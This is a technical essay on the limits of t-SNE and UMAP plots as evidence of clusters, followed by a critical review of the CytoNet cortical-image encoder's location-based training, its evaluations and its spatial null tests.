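Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, study DIET, a method that treats every training image as its own class and learns a weight vector for each. They assume that the data is already clustered, with each image belonging to exactly one real class and its hidden variables scattered around the centre of that class. At the lowest loss, all images of the same class have the same weight vector, and these vectors match the true class centres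 up to a linear transformation. DIET would thus discover the classes without labels. The simplified statement of the theorem doesn't require the classes to be equal in size.

This theorem comes closest to showing that learned clusters are real, but two of its conditions are hard to meet. All classes must have the same amount of internal variation. Altered copies of one image must also vary in the same way as the whole class, so two crops of one beagle photograph would be no more alike than crops of two different beagles. In real training, crops of one photograph often share a background, such as a sofa or a lawn. The theorem also assumes that discrete classes exist, so it doesn't cover what DIET would learn from a continuum such as the one Nellen and colleagues think they found in the mouse's visual cortex.

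## What t-SNE and UMAP plots can and cannot show

Most people first see the clusters in a feature space as separate groups of points on a two-dimensional plot, usually made with t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008, or UMAP, which followed in 2018. Two dimensions are too few to preserve all the distances between points, so each method keeps only some of the relations between them. This can exaggerate or hide groups, in addition to any effect of the training loss. Researchers have nevertheless used such plots to argue that an encoder groups brain tissue by area, or pathology slides by hospital.

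### How t-SNE places the points

t-SNE first turns distances in feature space into neighbour probabilities. For images $i$ and $j$ with feature vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$,

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Here $p_{j|i}$ is the probability of picking image $j$ as a neighbour of image $i$ when the chance of being picked falls with distance from $i$ along a bell curve of width $\sigma_i$. The program chooses each $\sigma_i$ so that these probabilities have a perplexity set by the user. Perplexity is the exponential of the entropy, $\exp(-\sum_j p_{j|i}\log p_{j|i})$, and acts as an effective number of neighbours. If 30 images were equally likely to be picked and the rest had zero probability, the perplexity would be 30. The program then averages the probabilities in the two directions and divides by the number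 of images, $n$, to get $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$.

On the plot, where image $i$ has the position $y_i$, similarity follows a different curve:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

t-SNE looks for the positions that minimise the mismatch between the two sets of numbers, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{i\ne j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

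A pair with a large $p_{ij}$ and a small $q_{ij}$ adds a lot to this sum, so the main penalty is for separating neighbours.

For distances on the page, t-SNE uses a curve with a heavier tail than the bell curve because a page has too little room. Ten clusters can all be equally far apart in ten dimensions, but no more than three points can be equally far apart on a page. With a bell curve of width 1, two points would be 2.1 units apart at a tenth of the maximum similarity and 3.0 apart at a hundredth. With t-SNE's curve, the distances are 3 and about 10. The larger distances make room for the clusters but also widen the gaps between them.

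t-SNE starts from an initial layout and moves the points step by step until it reaches a local minimum, so different starting layouts can give different plots. In the first steps, known as early exaggeration, it multiplies the attraction between neighbours, usually by 12. According to *Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025), t-SNE in effect clusters the points during this phase, and if the data are only weakly clustered, the phase has to stop early to avoid creating false clusters.

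UMAP uses only each point's $k$ nearest neighbours. It gives a neighbour at distance $d$ the similarity $\exp(-(d-d_{\min})/\sigma_i)$, where $d_{\min}$ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and $\sigma_i$ is a scale set separately for each point. It then pulls neighbours together on the plot and pushes each point away from a few others picked at random. *On UMAP's true loss function* (Damrich and Hamprecht, 2021) showed that this random sampling makes the repulsion far weaker than UMAP's published loss implies. By the paper's formula, for 10,000 points with 30 neighbours each and five random points per pull, the repulsion between most pairs has a weight of about 0.002 instead of 1. When Damrich and Hamprecht ran UMAP on 1,000 points that already lay in a flat ring, it thinned the ring almost to a line. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and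 colleagues, 2025) explains that UMAP's clusters also look tighter than t-SNE's because UMAP attracts neighbours more strongly.

### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that a t-SNE plot can't show how well separated the clusters are in the original space. Suppose that the squared distance between every two points grows by the same constant $C$. Writing $d_{ij}$ for the original distances, the neighbour probabilities become

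$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_k e^{-(d_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\;e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_k e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}$$

The factor containing $C$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. It cancels for any $\sigma_i$, so the width that gives the chosen perplexity also stays the same. The minimisation depends on the data only through these probabilities, so any layout that t-SNE could produce for one dataset, it could also produce for the other. Multiplying all the distances by a constant makes no difference either, because each $\sigma_i$ scales by the same constant.

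We can always build the second dataset by giving each point an extra coordinate of its own, which is $\sqrt{C/2}$ for that point and 0 for all the others. Any two points then differ in two of the new coordinates, and each adds $C/2$ to their squared distance.

The clusters become much less distinct, as the silhouette score shows. For point $i$, let $a_i$ be the average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b_i$ the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is

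$$s_i = \frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

averaged over all points. In the following example, there are two large clusters of equal size, and squared distances are 1 within a cluster and 9 between clusters.

| | Original | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance within / between clusters | 1 / 3 | 10.05 / 10.44 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Variance explained by cluster | 80% | 4% |
| Best two groups by k-means | the two clusters | the two clusters |
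| t-SNE plot | two islands | the same two islands |

The k-means result is the same because adding $C$ to every squared distance raises the k-means objective for any division into $k$ groups by exactly $C(n-k)/2$, which doesn't depend on who is in which group. Both datasets in this example contain the same two groups, but the groups account for most of the variation in one dataset and very little in the other. Bergam and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't show that t-SNE produces groups that aren't in the data.

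For an image encoder, the extra coordinates could represent anything else that varies between photographs, such as pose, lighting or background. When images vary independently in many such ways, these coordinates add nearly the same squared distance to every pair. A plot can therefore show beagles and whippets in clearly separate clusters whether breed explains 80% of the variance in the feature vectors or 4%. Ignoring the other variation is useful if it is noise, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge, but misleading if the question is what the encoder mainly represents.

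They also tried this on a standard dataset of 2,638 blood cells, with 50 numbers describing each cell's gene activity. They shrank all the squared distances and then added 1 to each, which made the cells almost equally far apart but kept each cell's neighbours in the same order. The t-SNE plots of the original and altered data were nearly indistinguishable, although the clusters in the altered data were far less separated. UMAP also drew similar clusters for both datasets, but in different positions. This is probably because UMAP subtracts $d_{\min}$, which exactly cancels a constant added to the distances but only roughly cancels one added to their squares.

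Many researchers reduce their data to a few dozen principal components before running t-SNE. This breaks the exact equality, but in Bergam and colleagues' tests on two simulated clusters, datasets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar plots.

Small differences in distance can also have large effects on a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the squared distances by about 1% or less. t-SNE drew very different arrangements depending on the changes. Li and Mossel (2026) proved in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that if the distances are exactly equal, the best possible t-SNE layout puts every point in the same place. All the structure in the 200-point plots therefore came from the small changes. To reach a perplexity well below the number of points, t-SNE has to shrink $\sigma_i$ until such small differences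 matter.

### One added point, and points far from the rest

In another experiment, Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and the t-SNE plot showed two clearly separate groups. When they added one point at the average of the others, it destroyed this pattern, while a plot of the first two principal components hardly changed.

This happens because in high dimensions, the centre of a dataset is usually closer to each point than the points are to one another. In the table's second dataset, the squared distance from the centre to every point is about 52.5, while the squared distance between points in the same cluster is 101. A point added at the centre therefore becomes every other point's nearest neighbour and takes much of the probability that would otherwise hold the clusters together. In the original dataset, the corresponding squared distances are 2.5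 and 1, so an added point would disrupt the clusters far less.

The damage persisted with 5,000 points. One added point affected UMAP less, though several could still change the shape of its clusters. Adding 220 specially constructed points to a dataset of 2,225 news articles halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues chose the positions of all the added points to distort the plots, so the experiments don't show how often such distortion happens by accident.

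t-SNE can hide outliers by pulling them towards the other points. Each point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1 however remote it is, so an outlier is attracted about as strongly as any other point. Bergam and colleagues proved that in a finished plot with many points, the gap between one point and the rest can't exceed about 3.3 times the width of the rest (or 3.3 units, if the rest are less than one unit wide). In practice, the gap seldom exceeded 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, principal component analysis kept most of the frauds apart from the ordinary transactions, but t-SNE mixed them together. t-SNE could likewise place an image unlike any other in a collection inside a cluster.

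### How many neighbours survive

A different plotting method wouldn't solve the whole problem. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) represent a dataset as a graph that links neighbouring points. A faithful plot must put all linked pairs closer than some distance $r$ and all other pairs at least $\alpha r$ apart, where an $\alpha$ below 1 allows some overlap. They proved that for almost all graphs on $n$ points, the number of dimensions needed grows at least in proportion to $\log n$, so no fixed number, such as two, is enough for large collections. In ordinary Euclidean space with no overlap allowed, 10,000 points would typically need hundreds of dimensions.

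"Almost all" here counts every possible graph equally, and a typical graph links each point to about half of the others at random. Real images are more orderly, since two neighbours of a photograph are often neighbours of each other. Snoeck and colleagues proved similar results for graphs with few links and for clustered graphs, but those graphs also have partly random links. Researchers have to measure how badly a plot distorts the neighbourhoods in their own image collection.

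In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on t-SNE and UMAP plots with its 30 nearest in the full data, for several collections of cells. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common, was above 0.7. A distance of 0.7 means that about 14 of the 30 neighbours are the same. They concluded that such plots are counterproductive even for exploration.

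Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* that a cell's neighbours on the plot usually differ from its neighbours in the original data but share its type. On three of these datasets, t-SNE and UMAP kept between 15% and 40% of each cell's ten nearest neighbours. But a vote among a cell's neighbours on the plot identified its type over 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% for a plot of two principal components. The type labels came from clustering the same data, which could have favoured methods that emphasise clusters, but simulated cells with known types led to the same conclusions.

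Lause and colleagues also found much higher silhouette scores on the plots than in the full data. They take this as a sign that distances in the full space are a poor guide to cell types. Bergam and colleagues' theorem also gives reason to expect higher scores on the plots, since t-SNE ignores any distance that all pairs share. On either explanation, the width of a gap in a plot doesn't measure the separation in feature space.

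Two groups proved in 2018 and 2019 that t-SNE shows clusters in the data if they are compact and far enough apart. But Li and Mossel note that these proofs assume much stronger early exaggeration than people use in practice.

### Checks in the full feature space

A plot is a good source of hypotheses. It can reveal duplicated images, wrong labels or an unexpected group, and colouring the points by camera or collection date may explain that group. The plot can't support claims about how far apart two clusters are, because their relative positions may be arbitrary. De Bodt and colleagues also advise against running a clustering algorithm on the two-dimensional coordinates, because the distortions would affect its results too.

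Separate clusters in a t-SNE or UMAP plot are weak evidence that the data contains distinct categories. De Bodt and colleagues plotted cells from lab-grown brain tissue that developed continuously over 120 days. Some methods showed this progression as a continuous path, but UMAP and especially t-SNE emphasised individual clusters. Nellen and colleagues concluded that the neurons in the mouse's visual cortex form a continuum. If they are right, t-SNE and UMAP could still show those neurons as separate groups.

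Neighbour recall is the share of an image's $k$ nearest neighbours in feature space that are also among its $k$ nearest on the plot. If it is low, the plot is a poor guide to which individual images are most alike. An average over all images can hide areas of the plot where recall is low. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* describes a way to find the unreliable points.

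Repeating the plot with several random starting layouts and perplexities helps identify accidental patterns. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) notes that t-SNE can create clusters that are absent from the data and that the settings strongly affect the result. Leaving out some images each time would also show whether a pattern depends on a few points.

None of these repetitions would reveal Bergam and colleagues' impostor, because it has the same neighbours as the original and therefore the same neighbour recall and matching plots at every perplexity. The silhouette score in the full feature space distinguishes the two, and should accompany any claim that clusters are well separated. A low score means that the groups are a small part of how the images differ. They may still be present, since k-means could find them in the example with a score of 0.04.

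When an expected group is missing from a plot, the cause may be the features, the settings or the layout. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, test this on the weighted neighbour graph that t-SNE or UMAP builds before placing any points. For each image, they measure precision, the share of its total link weight that goes to images with the same label, and recall, how many of the images with that label it links to. If beagles link mostly to whippets in this graph, no layout based on it will separate the breeds. Other settings may give a better graph, but if none does, the features themselves probably don't group the dogs by breed. If the graph separates the breeds but the plot mixes them, the layout is the cause.

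## CytoNet and the anatomy of the human cortex

CytoNet is an encoder for microscope images of the human cortex. In a UMAP plot of its features, patches from the same area lie together, even though its training used no area labels. This isn't enough to show that CytoNet discovered brain areas by itself, because its loss pulls together patches from nearby places and each area occupies a continuous stretch of cortex. An encoder that had learned only where each patch came from would give a similar plot. So CytoNet's features are evidence about brain tissue mainly where they match something that location can't explain.

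### Cortical areas and the Julich Brain Atlas

The cortex is a folded sheet of tissue, about 2 to 4.5 millimetres thick, that covers the brain. Most of it has six layers of cells, but the density, shape and layering of the cells differ from place to place. Anatomists use this cellular architecture, or cytoarchitecture, to divide the cortex into areas, as *Cytoarchitecture in Words* (2026) describes. Some areas are easy to recognise, such as the primary visual cortex, which has a conspicuous stripe, and the primary motor cortex, which contains giant neurons called Betz cells, but many neighbouring areas differ only slightly.

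To map the areas, researchers cut a postmortem brain into thin sections, stain the cell bodies and measure how the arrangement of cells changes along the cortex. They place a border where the change is largest. This is slow, so experts usually annotate only some areas in some sections. The Julich Brain Atlas combines such maps from several brains, after aligning each brain to a common reference brain. It gives the probability of finding each area at each point, so researchers can use it to assign an area to a patch from the patch's coordinates alone. The atlas is still growing and doesn't yet cover the whole cortex. One brain, BigBrain, is also available as a detailed three-dimensional model, and EBRAINS's *From a probabilistic brain map to individual cell bodies in the BigBrain* offers its sections at a resolution of a thousandth of a millimetre.

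### From measured distances to SpatialNCE

CytoNet's training method grew out of two earlier attempts to learn from such sections. Spitzer, Kiwitz and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Cytoarchitectonic Segmentation of Human Brain Areas with Self-supervised Siamese Networks*, trained a network $f$ on pairs of patches from BigBrain. The loss for a pair was

$$\bigl|\,\lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert^2 - d\,\bigr|$$

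where $d$ is the distance between the two patches along the surface of the cortex. A second term trained the network to predict each patch's coordinates. After fine-tuning on expert labels, the network's maps of visual areas overlapped with the experts' maps by 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for a network that started from random weights.

If the network had minimised this loss perfectly, evenly spaced patches would have had evenly spaced feature vectors. Instead, the vectors changed sharply at the border between the primary visual cortex and the neighbouring area in several consecutive sections. Because the loss penalised that jump, the jump is good evidence that the network responded to the tissue. However, the vectors also jumped where the cortex curved strongly and where the section cut through it at a slant, so a jump alone can't identify a border.

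Schiffer, Amunts and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Representation Learning for Whole Brain Cytoarchitectonic Mapping*, first tried SimCLR, which trains a network to match altered copies of the same patch. The features captured blood vessels but missed the cellular details that distinguish areas. Rotating a patch or changing its brightness leaves its vessels recognisable, so a network can easily use them to match the copies. The researchers then treated two patches as similar if experts had assigned them to the same area, which worked better but required labels. On a new brain, the resulting classifier had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.25, compared with 0.23 for ordinary supervised training. Starting from Spitzer and colleagues' weights gave only 0.11, perhaps because those weights came from a single brain.

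Schiffer, Boztoprak and colleagues (2025), in *CytoNet*, again used location as the training signal, but with many brains. They trained the model on one million patches from nine brains and held out five others. Each patch is about 4 millimetres wide, which is enough to include the full thickness of the cortex in most places. The main version combines an older type of image network with a vision transformer and outputs 768 numbers per patch.

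Its loss, SpatialNCE, is a version of InfoNCE. Instead of having one matching partner, each patch $i$ has every other patch $j$ in the batch as a partner, with a weight $\omega_{ij}$ that depends on distance:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{z_i\cdot z_k/\tau}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{\sum_{j\neq i}\omega_{ij}\log q_{ij}}{\sum_{j\neq i}\omega_{ij}}$$

$$\omega_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

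Here $z_i$ is the patch's vector after a projection head, scaled to length 1, and $p_i$ is its position in the reference brain. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.07, and $\sigma$, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, is 10 millimetres. The weight is $e^{-25/200}$, or 0.88, for two patches 5 millimetres apart and $e^{-900/200}$, or 0.011, for two patches 30 millimetres apart, so the nearer pair counts about 80 times as much. The two patches can come from different brains, since all the brains share the reference coordinates. The network receives only the image, so it has to infer location from the tissue.

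The fraction $q_{ij}$ is the probability of picking patch $j$ as a partner for patch $i$. The loss is lowest when these probabilities are proportional to the weights, and taking logarithms of both gives

$$z_i\cdot z_j = \text{constant} - \frac{\tau}{2\sigma^2}\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert^2$$

The ideal feature space for this loss is in effect a map of the brain. With CytoNet's settings, the ideal similarity of two patches falls by 0.009 over 5 millimetres and by 0.32 over 30 millimetres. The formula can't hold across the whole brain, because beyond about 76 millimetres the similarity would have to fall by more than 2, the full range of cosine similarity.

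Schiffer and colleagues also trained SimCLR on the same kind of images and confirmed the earlier problem. For four randomly chosen patches, they found the patches with the most similar SimCLR features. These had similar tissue shapes or blood vessel patterns, but often came from other brain areas. Four patches are a small sample, but the classification scores are consistent with this result. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for 113 areas, with each area counted equally. On brains that supplied training data, the best SimCLR model scored 0.25 with a linear probe, compared with 0.72 for CytoNet. Increasing the training set from 200,000 to one million patches lowered the SimCLR score to 0.15. Two patches a few millimetres apart contain different vessels, so representing vessels helps an encoder much less with SpatialNCE than with SimCLR.

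### Results that location-based training makes likely

CytoNet's features vary smoothly with position in the brain, and a linear regression can predict a patch's coordinates from them. When Schiffer and colleagues fitted such a regression to BigBrain and applied it to the other training brains, its typical error was about 10 millimetres from top to bottom, 12 from front to back and 20 from left to right. The training loss had used these brains' coordinates as targets, so the result mainly confirms that training worked.

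The match between the UMAP plot and the atlas is partly circular. The plot's colours show the atlas's most probable area at each patch's coordinates, so location determined both which patches the loss pulled together and which received the same colour. The plot would look much the same if the encoder had captured location and nothing about the borders between areas.

A comparison between brains has the same weakness. For each brain, Schiffer and colleagues calculated the average similarity between the features of every pair of areas. The resulting tables agreed closely from brain to brain, with an average correlation of 0.88. Schiffer and colleagues take this as confirmation that CytoNet encodes stable relationships between areas. But two areas that are close together in the reference brain are close together in every aligned brain, and the loss favours giving them similar features in each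 one. The tables would therefore agree even if the features contained only location.

CytoNet's mistakes were also mostly close to the right area. In the brains used for pretraining, about 80% of its wrong classifications named an area directly next to the right one, and over 95% named an area at most two steps away. The researchers link this to the difficulty of placing borders, which human experts are also uncertain about. An encoder that captured only location, to within a centimetre, would make similar mistakes. Virchow2, an encoder for pathology slides that was not trained on brain location, made more errors that named distant areas.

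### The central sulcus and cell density

The central sulcus is a deep fold with the motor cortex on its front wall and the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, on its back wall. Patches on opposite walls can be only a few millimetres apart in a straight line, so SpatialNCE gives them a high weight and pulls them together. Yet they lie on opposite sides of a gap in the UMAP plot. The tissue differs clearly between the walls: the motor cortex is 3.3 to 4.5 millimetres thick, while part of the somatosensory cortex is only about 2 millimetres thick. This separation is stronger evidence than the general match with the atlas because the training loss favours the opposite result. But UMAP can exaggerate gaps. A firmer test would compare similarities in the full feature space between patches on opposite walls and patches equally far apart within one area.

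Schiffer and colleagues acknowledge that their loss favours smooth features and that a larger $\sigma$ could blur sharp borders. They answer that the encoder still doesn't simply follow location at sharp transitions such as the central sulcus. They also argue that using distances only as weights, rather than matching them directly as Spitzer and colleagues did, leaves room for variation unrelated to location. The gap at the central sulcus supports this answer for one very distinct border, but it doesn't show that subtler borders survive. Training the encoder with several values of $\sigma$ would help test whether they do.

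Measuring distance along the folded surface would remove much of the pull between the two walls. Schiffer and colleagues trained a smaller version of CytoNet this way, and its classification scores fell slightly, by 0.05 on training brains and 0.015 on new ones. They conclude that the training signal doesn't need to be very precise. But they kept $\sigma$ at 10 millimetres even though distances along the surface are longer than straight-line distances, so each patch had fewer close partners. This could also explain the lower scores.

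Cell density is another property that location doesn't explain well. The researchers detected individual cells in patches from BigBrain and calculated the density in each layer. A linear regression predicted these densities accurately from CytoNet's features, but poorly from coordinates. CytoNet's features also predicted density better than intensity profiles, which record how dark the tissue is at 200 depths between the outer surface of the cortex and the white matter beneath it. CytoNet must therefore preserve information about the cells themselves. It is less certain that training is responsible, since cell density affects how dark each layer looks, and an untrained network might preserve that too.

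The features also predicted the thickness and curvature of the cortex and the angle at which the blade had cut it. Those scores may be somewhat too high, because neighbouring patches overlap, and Schiffer and colleagues describe keeping neighbouring tissue out of the test set only for a different experiment, on functional networks.

The loss does little to directly encourage CytoNet to represent the layers within a patch, yet a linear classifier could outline all six from its features, with a macro-F1 of 0.77. The score was 0.79 with features from UNI, another pathology encoder. CytoNet's features therefore contain information about layers, but an encoder can learn this information without any training on brain anatomy.

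### Leaving out the test brain

BigBrain was one of the nine training brains, and Schiffer and colleagues took most of the measurements above from it. As a control, they trained another version of CytoNet with a different brain in its place. This version still predicted most of BigBrain's structural properties, including cell densities, about as well as the original did, but the R² for left-right position fell from 0.71 to 0.02.

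The two halves of the brain are nearly mirror images, and training flipped and rotated the patches at random, so a patch offers few general clues about which side it came from. CytoNet saw each patch 150 times and must have learned to recognise the left and right sides of the particular brains it trained on. The five held-out brains show the same pattern. The regression fitted to BigBrain misplaced their patches by about 40 millimetres from left to right, roughly the error from always guessing the midline. Front-to-back errors increased by less, to between 22 and 30 millimetres, so some information about location carries over to new brains.

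Area classification allows a similar comparison, and its labels are less circular than the colours on the UMAP plot because experts drew the borders on the tissue. Schiffer and colleagues trained linear probes on eight of the nine pretraining brains and tested them on three groups. The "seen" group is the same eight brains, tested on separate sections. The "transfer" group is the ninth brain, which was used in pretraining but not to train the probes. The five "unseen" brains were used for neither. The table gives macro-F1 scores for CytoNet and two variants.

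| Version | Seen | Transfer | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CytoNet | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Pretrained with another reference brain template | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Probe on the projection head's output | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

CytoNet's score of 0.30 on unseen brains is the best evidence here that it learned something general about tissue. On seen brains, every test section has training sections from the same brain nearby, so a probe can use features specific to that brain. On unseen brains, the best of the general and pathology encoders scored 0.12, and an encoder that learned from area labels scored 0.28. Random guessing among 113 areas would score about 0.01.

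The second row suggests that some of the 0.72 depends on location. With the same tissue and area labels, changing only the coordinates used in pretraining lowered the score on seen brains by 0.14 but hardly affected the other scores. If CytoNet had classified the seen brains only by general features of their tissue, the change should have affected all the scores about equally.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. When the researchers continued pretraining with patches from one of the unseen brains, the score on that brain rose from 0.25 to 0.47, although the probe still had no labels from it. They recommend this as a low-effort way to adapt CytoNet to a new brain. The extra training showed the encoder that brain's tissue, but it also used each patch's location as a target. Some of the gain could therefore come from the encoder better recognizing where a patch lies, which is useful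 for drawing maps but is weaker evidence about cytoarchitecture.

Most published evidence on CytoNet comes from the group that built it. The closest thing to an outside test used the Allen Adult Human Brain Atlas, for which another laboratory stained and annotated a single brain. With linear probes trained and tested on different sections of this brain, CytoNet scored 0.46 and Virchow2, which is almost six times as large, scored 0.49. Fine-tuning raised CytoNet's score to 0.65, but the researchers didn't fine-tune Virchow2. So CytoNet's frozen features had no advantage on another laboratory's images, although they had a large advantage on unseen brains from its own laboratory.

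Other groups are also trying encoders with no brain-specific training. *An effective interactive brain cytoarchitectonic parcellation framework using pretrained foundation model* (2026) describes a tool that fits a small decoder to frozen features from a model trained on ordinary photographs, using an expert's rough scribbles as labels. The tool offers an alternative without a location-based loss, though the paper doesn't test CytoNet.

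### Functional networks and spatial nulls

Brain scans of living people show that some parts of the cortex tend to be active together. The Yeo7 and Yeo17 maps divide the cortex into 7 and 17 such networks, and the DiFuMo64 map divides it into 64 finer components. Schiffer and colleagues tested whether the first 32 principal components of BigBrain's tissue features could predict each point's label in these maps. They compared the result with that of a classifier that received only the point's three coordinates.

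| Map | Coordinates | CytoNet | Both | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeo7 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.071 |
| Yeo17 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.0084 |
| DiFuMo64 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

The first three columns of scores are macro-F1. The p-values are for CytoNet's advantage over coordinates, and only the Yeo17 result is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

Even an advantage of 0.23 on Yeo7 needs a test, because the coordinate classifier was weak. It was linear, so it could give each network only one flat-sided block of space, but many networks consist of several separate pieces. CytoNet's 32 components could contain curved functions of location, which would let a linear classifier draw more complicated regions even if the features held no other information.

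Smooth maps can also correlate by chance. Suppose someone measures two properties at 1,000 points around a ring, and each property rises and falls once, like a cosine wave. If the two peaks are an angle $\varphi$ apart, the correlation between the properties is $\cos\varphi$. If the peaks are placed at random, the correlation is above 0.5 or below −0.5 two thirds of the time. In a standard test that treats the 1,000 points as independent, such a correlation would be overwhelming evidence of a relationship.

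Brain maps are smooth, meaning that neighbouring regions resemble each other. *Five energy metabolism pathways show distinct regional distributions and lifespan trajectories* attributes this resemblance to both biology and technical steps such as image smoothing. To account for smoothness, researchers use a spatial null, a set of comparison maps that are as smooth as the real one but misplaced. A spin test creates these maps by projecting the cortex onto a sphere and rotating one map by random angles. The regions keep nearly the same sizes and shapes but no longer lie over the right tissue. In the ring example, two thirds of the rotations would produce a correlation at least as strong as a real one of 0.5, so the real correlation would not be unusual. According to *Transcriptional cartography integrates multiscale biology of the human cortex*, the spin test is the most effective way to limit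 false positives when maps are very smooth.

Schiffer and colleagues rotated the network labels, repeated the classification and recorded CytoNet's advantage over coordinates, $\Delta$, each time. For $N$ rotations, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+\#\{\Delta_{\text{spin}}\ge\Delta_{\text{observed}}\}}{1+N}$$

The p-value for Yeo17 was 0.0028, meaning that 27 of the 10,000 rotated maps gave CytoNet at least as large an advantage as the real map did. The researchers corrected for testing three maps by multiplying the smallest p-value by 3 and the next by 2. This gave 0.0084 for Yeo17 and raised Yeo7 from 0.036 to 0.071. The version of CytoNet never trained on BigBrain showed the same pattern, with a corrected p-value of 0.011 for Yeo17.

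The DiFuMo64 result shows why the test was necessary. CytoNet's advantage over coordinates was at least as large on about 95% of the rotated maps as on the real map. Its features described almost any smooth map better than raw coordinates did, including maps rotated out of place.

The Yeo17 result is good evidence that CytoNet's features match this functional map more closely than smoothness alone would produce, but it doesn't establish that cell patterns account for the match. The features also predict how strongly the cortex curves, and rotating the labels misaligns them with the folds as well as the cells. If network borders tend to follow folds, an encoder could pass the test partly because its features reflect folding.

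A spin test can also miss real correlations between two group-average maps. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) show in *Clarifying and extending permutation tests on brain map correspondence through mixed-effects modeling* that using the test for these correlations assumes equally smooth variation everywhere on the cortex, which real maps don't have. They propose resampling the people in a study instead, which detected far more of the nonzero correlations in simulations.

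However, that method tests something different from a spin test. To produce correlations of a chosen size, Wang and colleagues rotated a real map of cortical thickness until its correlation with a map of fold depth reached that size. Their method correctly detected that the correlation wasn't zero, but these were accidental matches, which a spin test is meant to discount. The method also needs data from many people, whereas CytoNet's features in this experiment came from one brain. The Yeo7 result is best treated as unresolved, though a different kind of spatial null could help settle it. *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation* describes BrainSMASH, which shuffles a map's values and then smooths them to restore the original smoothness, and a newer method that randomly rotates the basic wave patterns that make up a map.

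### Differences between individual brains

Patches on CytoNet's UMAP plot group most strongly by individual brain. Schiffer and colleagues measured the grouping with the Calinski–Harabasz index, which is higher when groups are compact and far apart. The index was 2,518 for brains and 720 for areas. The loss pulls together patches from the same place in different brains, so it doesn't favour grouping by brain. The encoder's output still contains differences between brains, and the projection head removes many of them before the loss is applied.

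Schiffer and colleagues regard at least part of this grouping as real anatomy, because earlier work found that one area can differ more between people than two areas differ within a person. Probes on the projection head's output also classify areas much less accurately than probes on its input, and Schiffer and colleagues infer that the information the head removes helps to distinguish areas. But the head may also remove other useful information, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the differences between brains help.

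The grouping could also come from laboratory processing. Each brain was fixed, cut and stained separately, so differences in processing coincide with differences between people. Schiffer and colleagues found in 2020 that two clusters of similar visual areas differed mainly in which brains the patches came from, and they considered this undesirable. In the CytoNet paper, they write that it remains unclear whether the grouping reflects cells, staining batches or something else.

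Staining could also affect results within a single brain. The researchers cut each brain into slices along the front-to-back axis, so if the stain gradually darkened or lightened through the series, an encoder could use it to estimate a patch's position. There is some reason to suspect this, because the intensity profiles predicted front-to-back position better than most other properties. Real differences in tissue along that axis could have the same effect.

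EBRAINS, the European research infrastructure that hosts the atlas, reports that CytoNet has since trained on 21 brains using the JUPITER supercomputer. The larger training run may improve performance on new brains, but it won't separate the effects of anatomy from those of staining if the laboratory processes each brain only once. Staining neighbouring sections of the same brain in different batches would be a more direct test, because their anatomy is nearly the same.

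### How many areas a region contains

Since the atlas is unfinished, an encoder would be especially useful if it could divide uncharted cortex into areas. Schiffer and colleagues tested this on the frontal pole and Broca's region, which is important for speech. Experts had already divided each into two areas. The team ran k-means separately on each side of each brain, because otherwise the clusters mostly separated left from right. With two clusters, CytoNet's features matched the known areas better than Virchow2's features or intensity profiles did in all eight comparisons.

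Part of this advantage may again come from location. Each region consists of two neighbouring areas, and k-means on the coordinates alone would also divide it into two neighbouring pieces. Virchow2 had no location-based training that could help it in this way. Adding coordinates to the comparison would show how much the tissue contributes. (k-means also favours equal groups, which helps if the two areas happen to be similar in size.)

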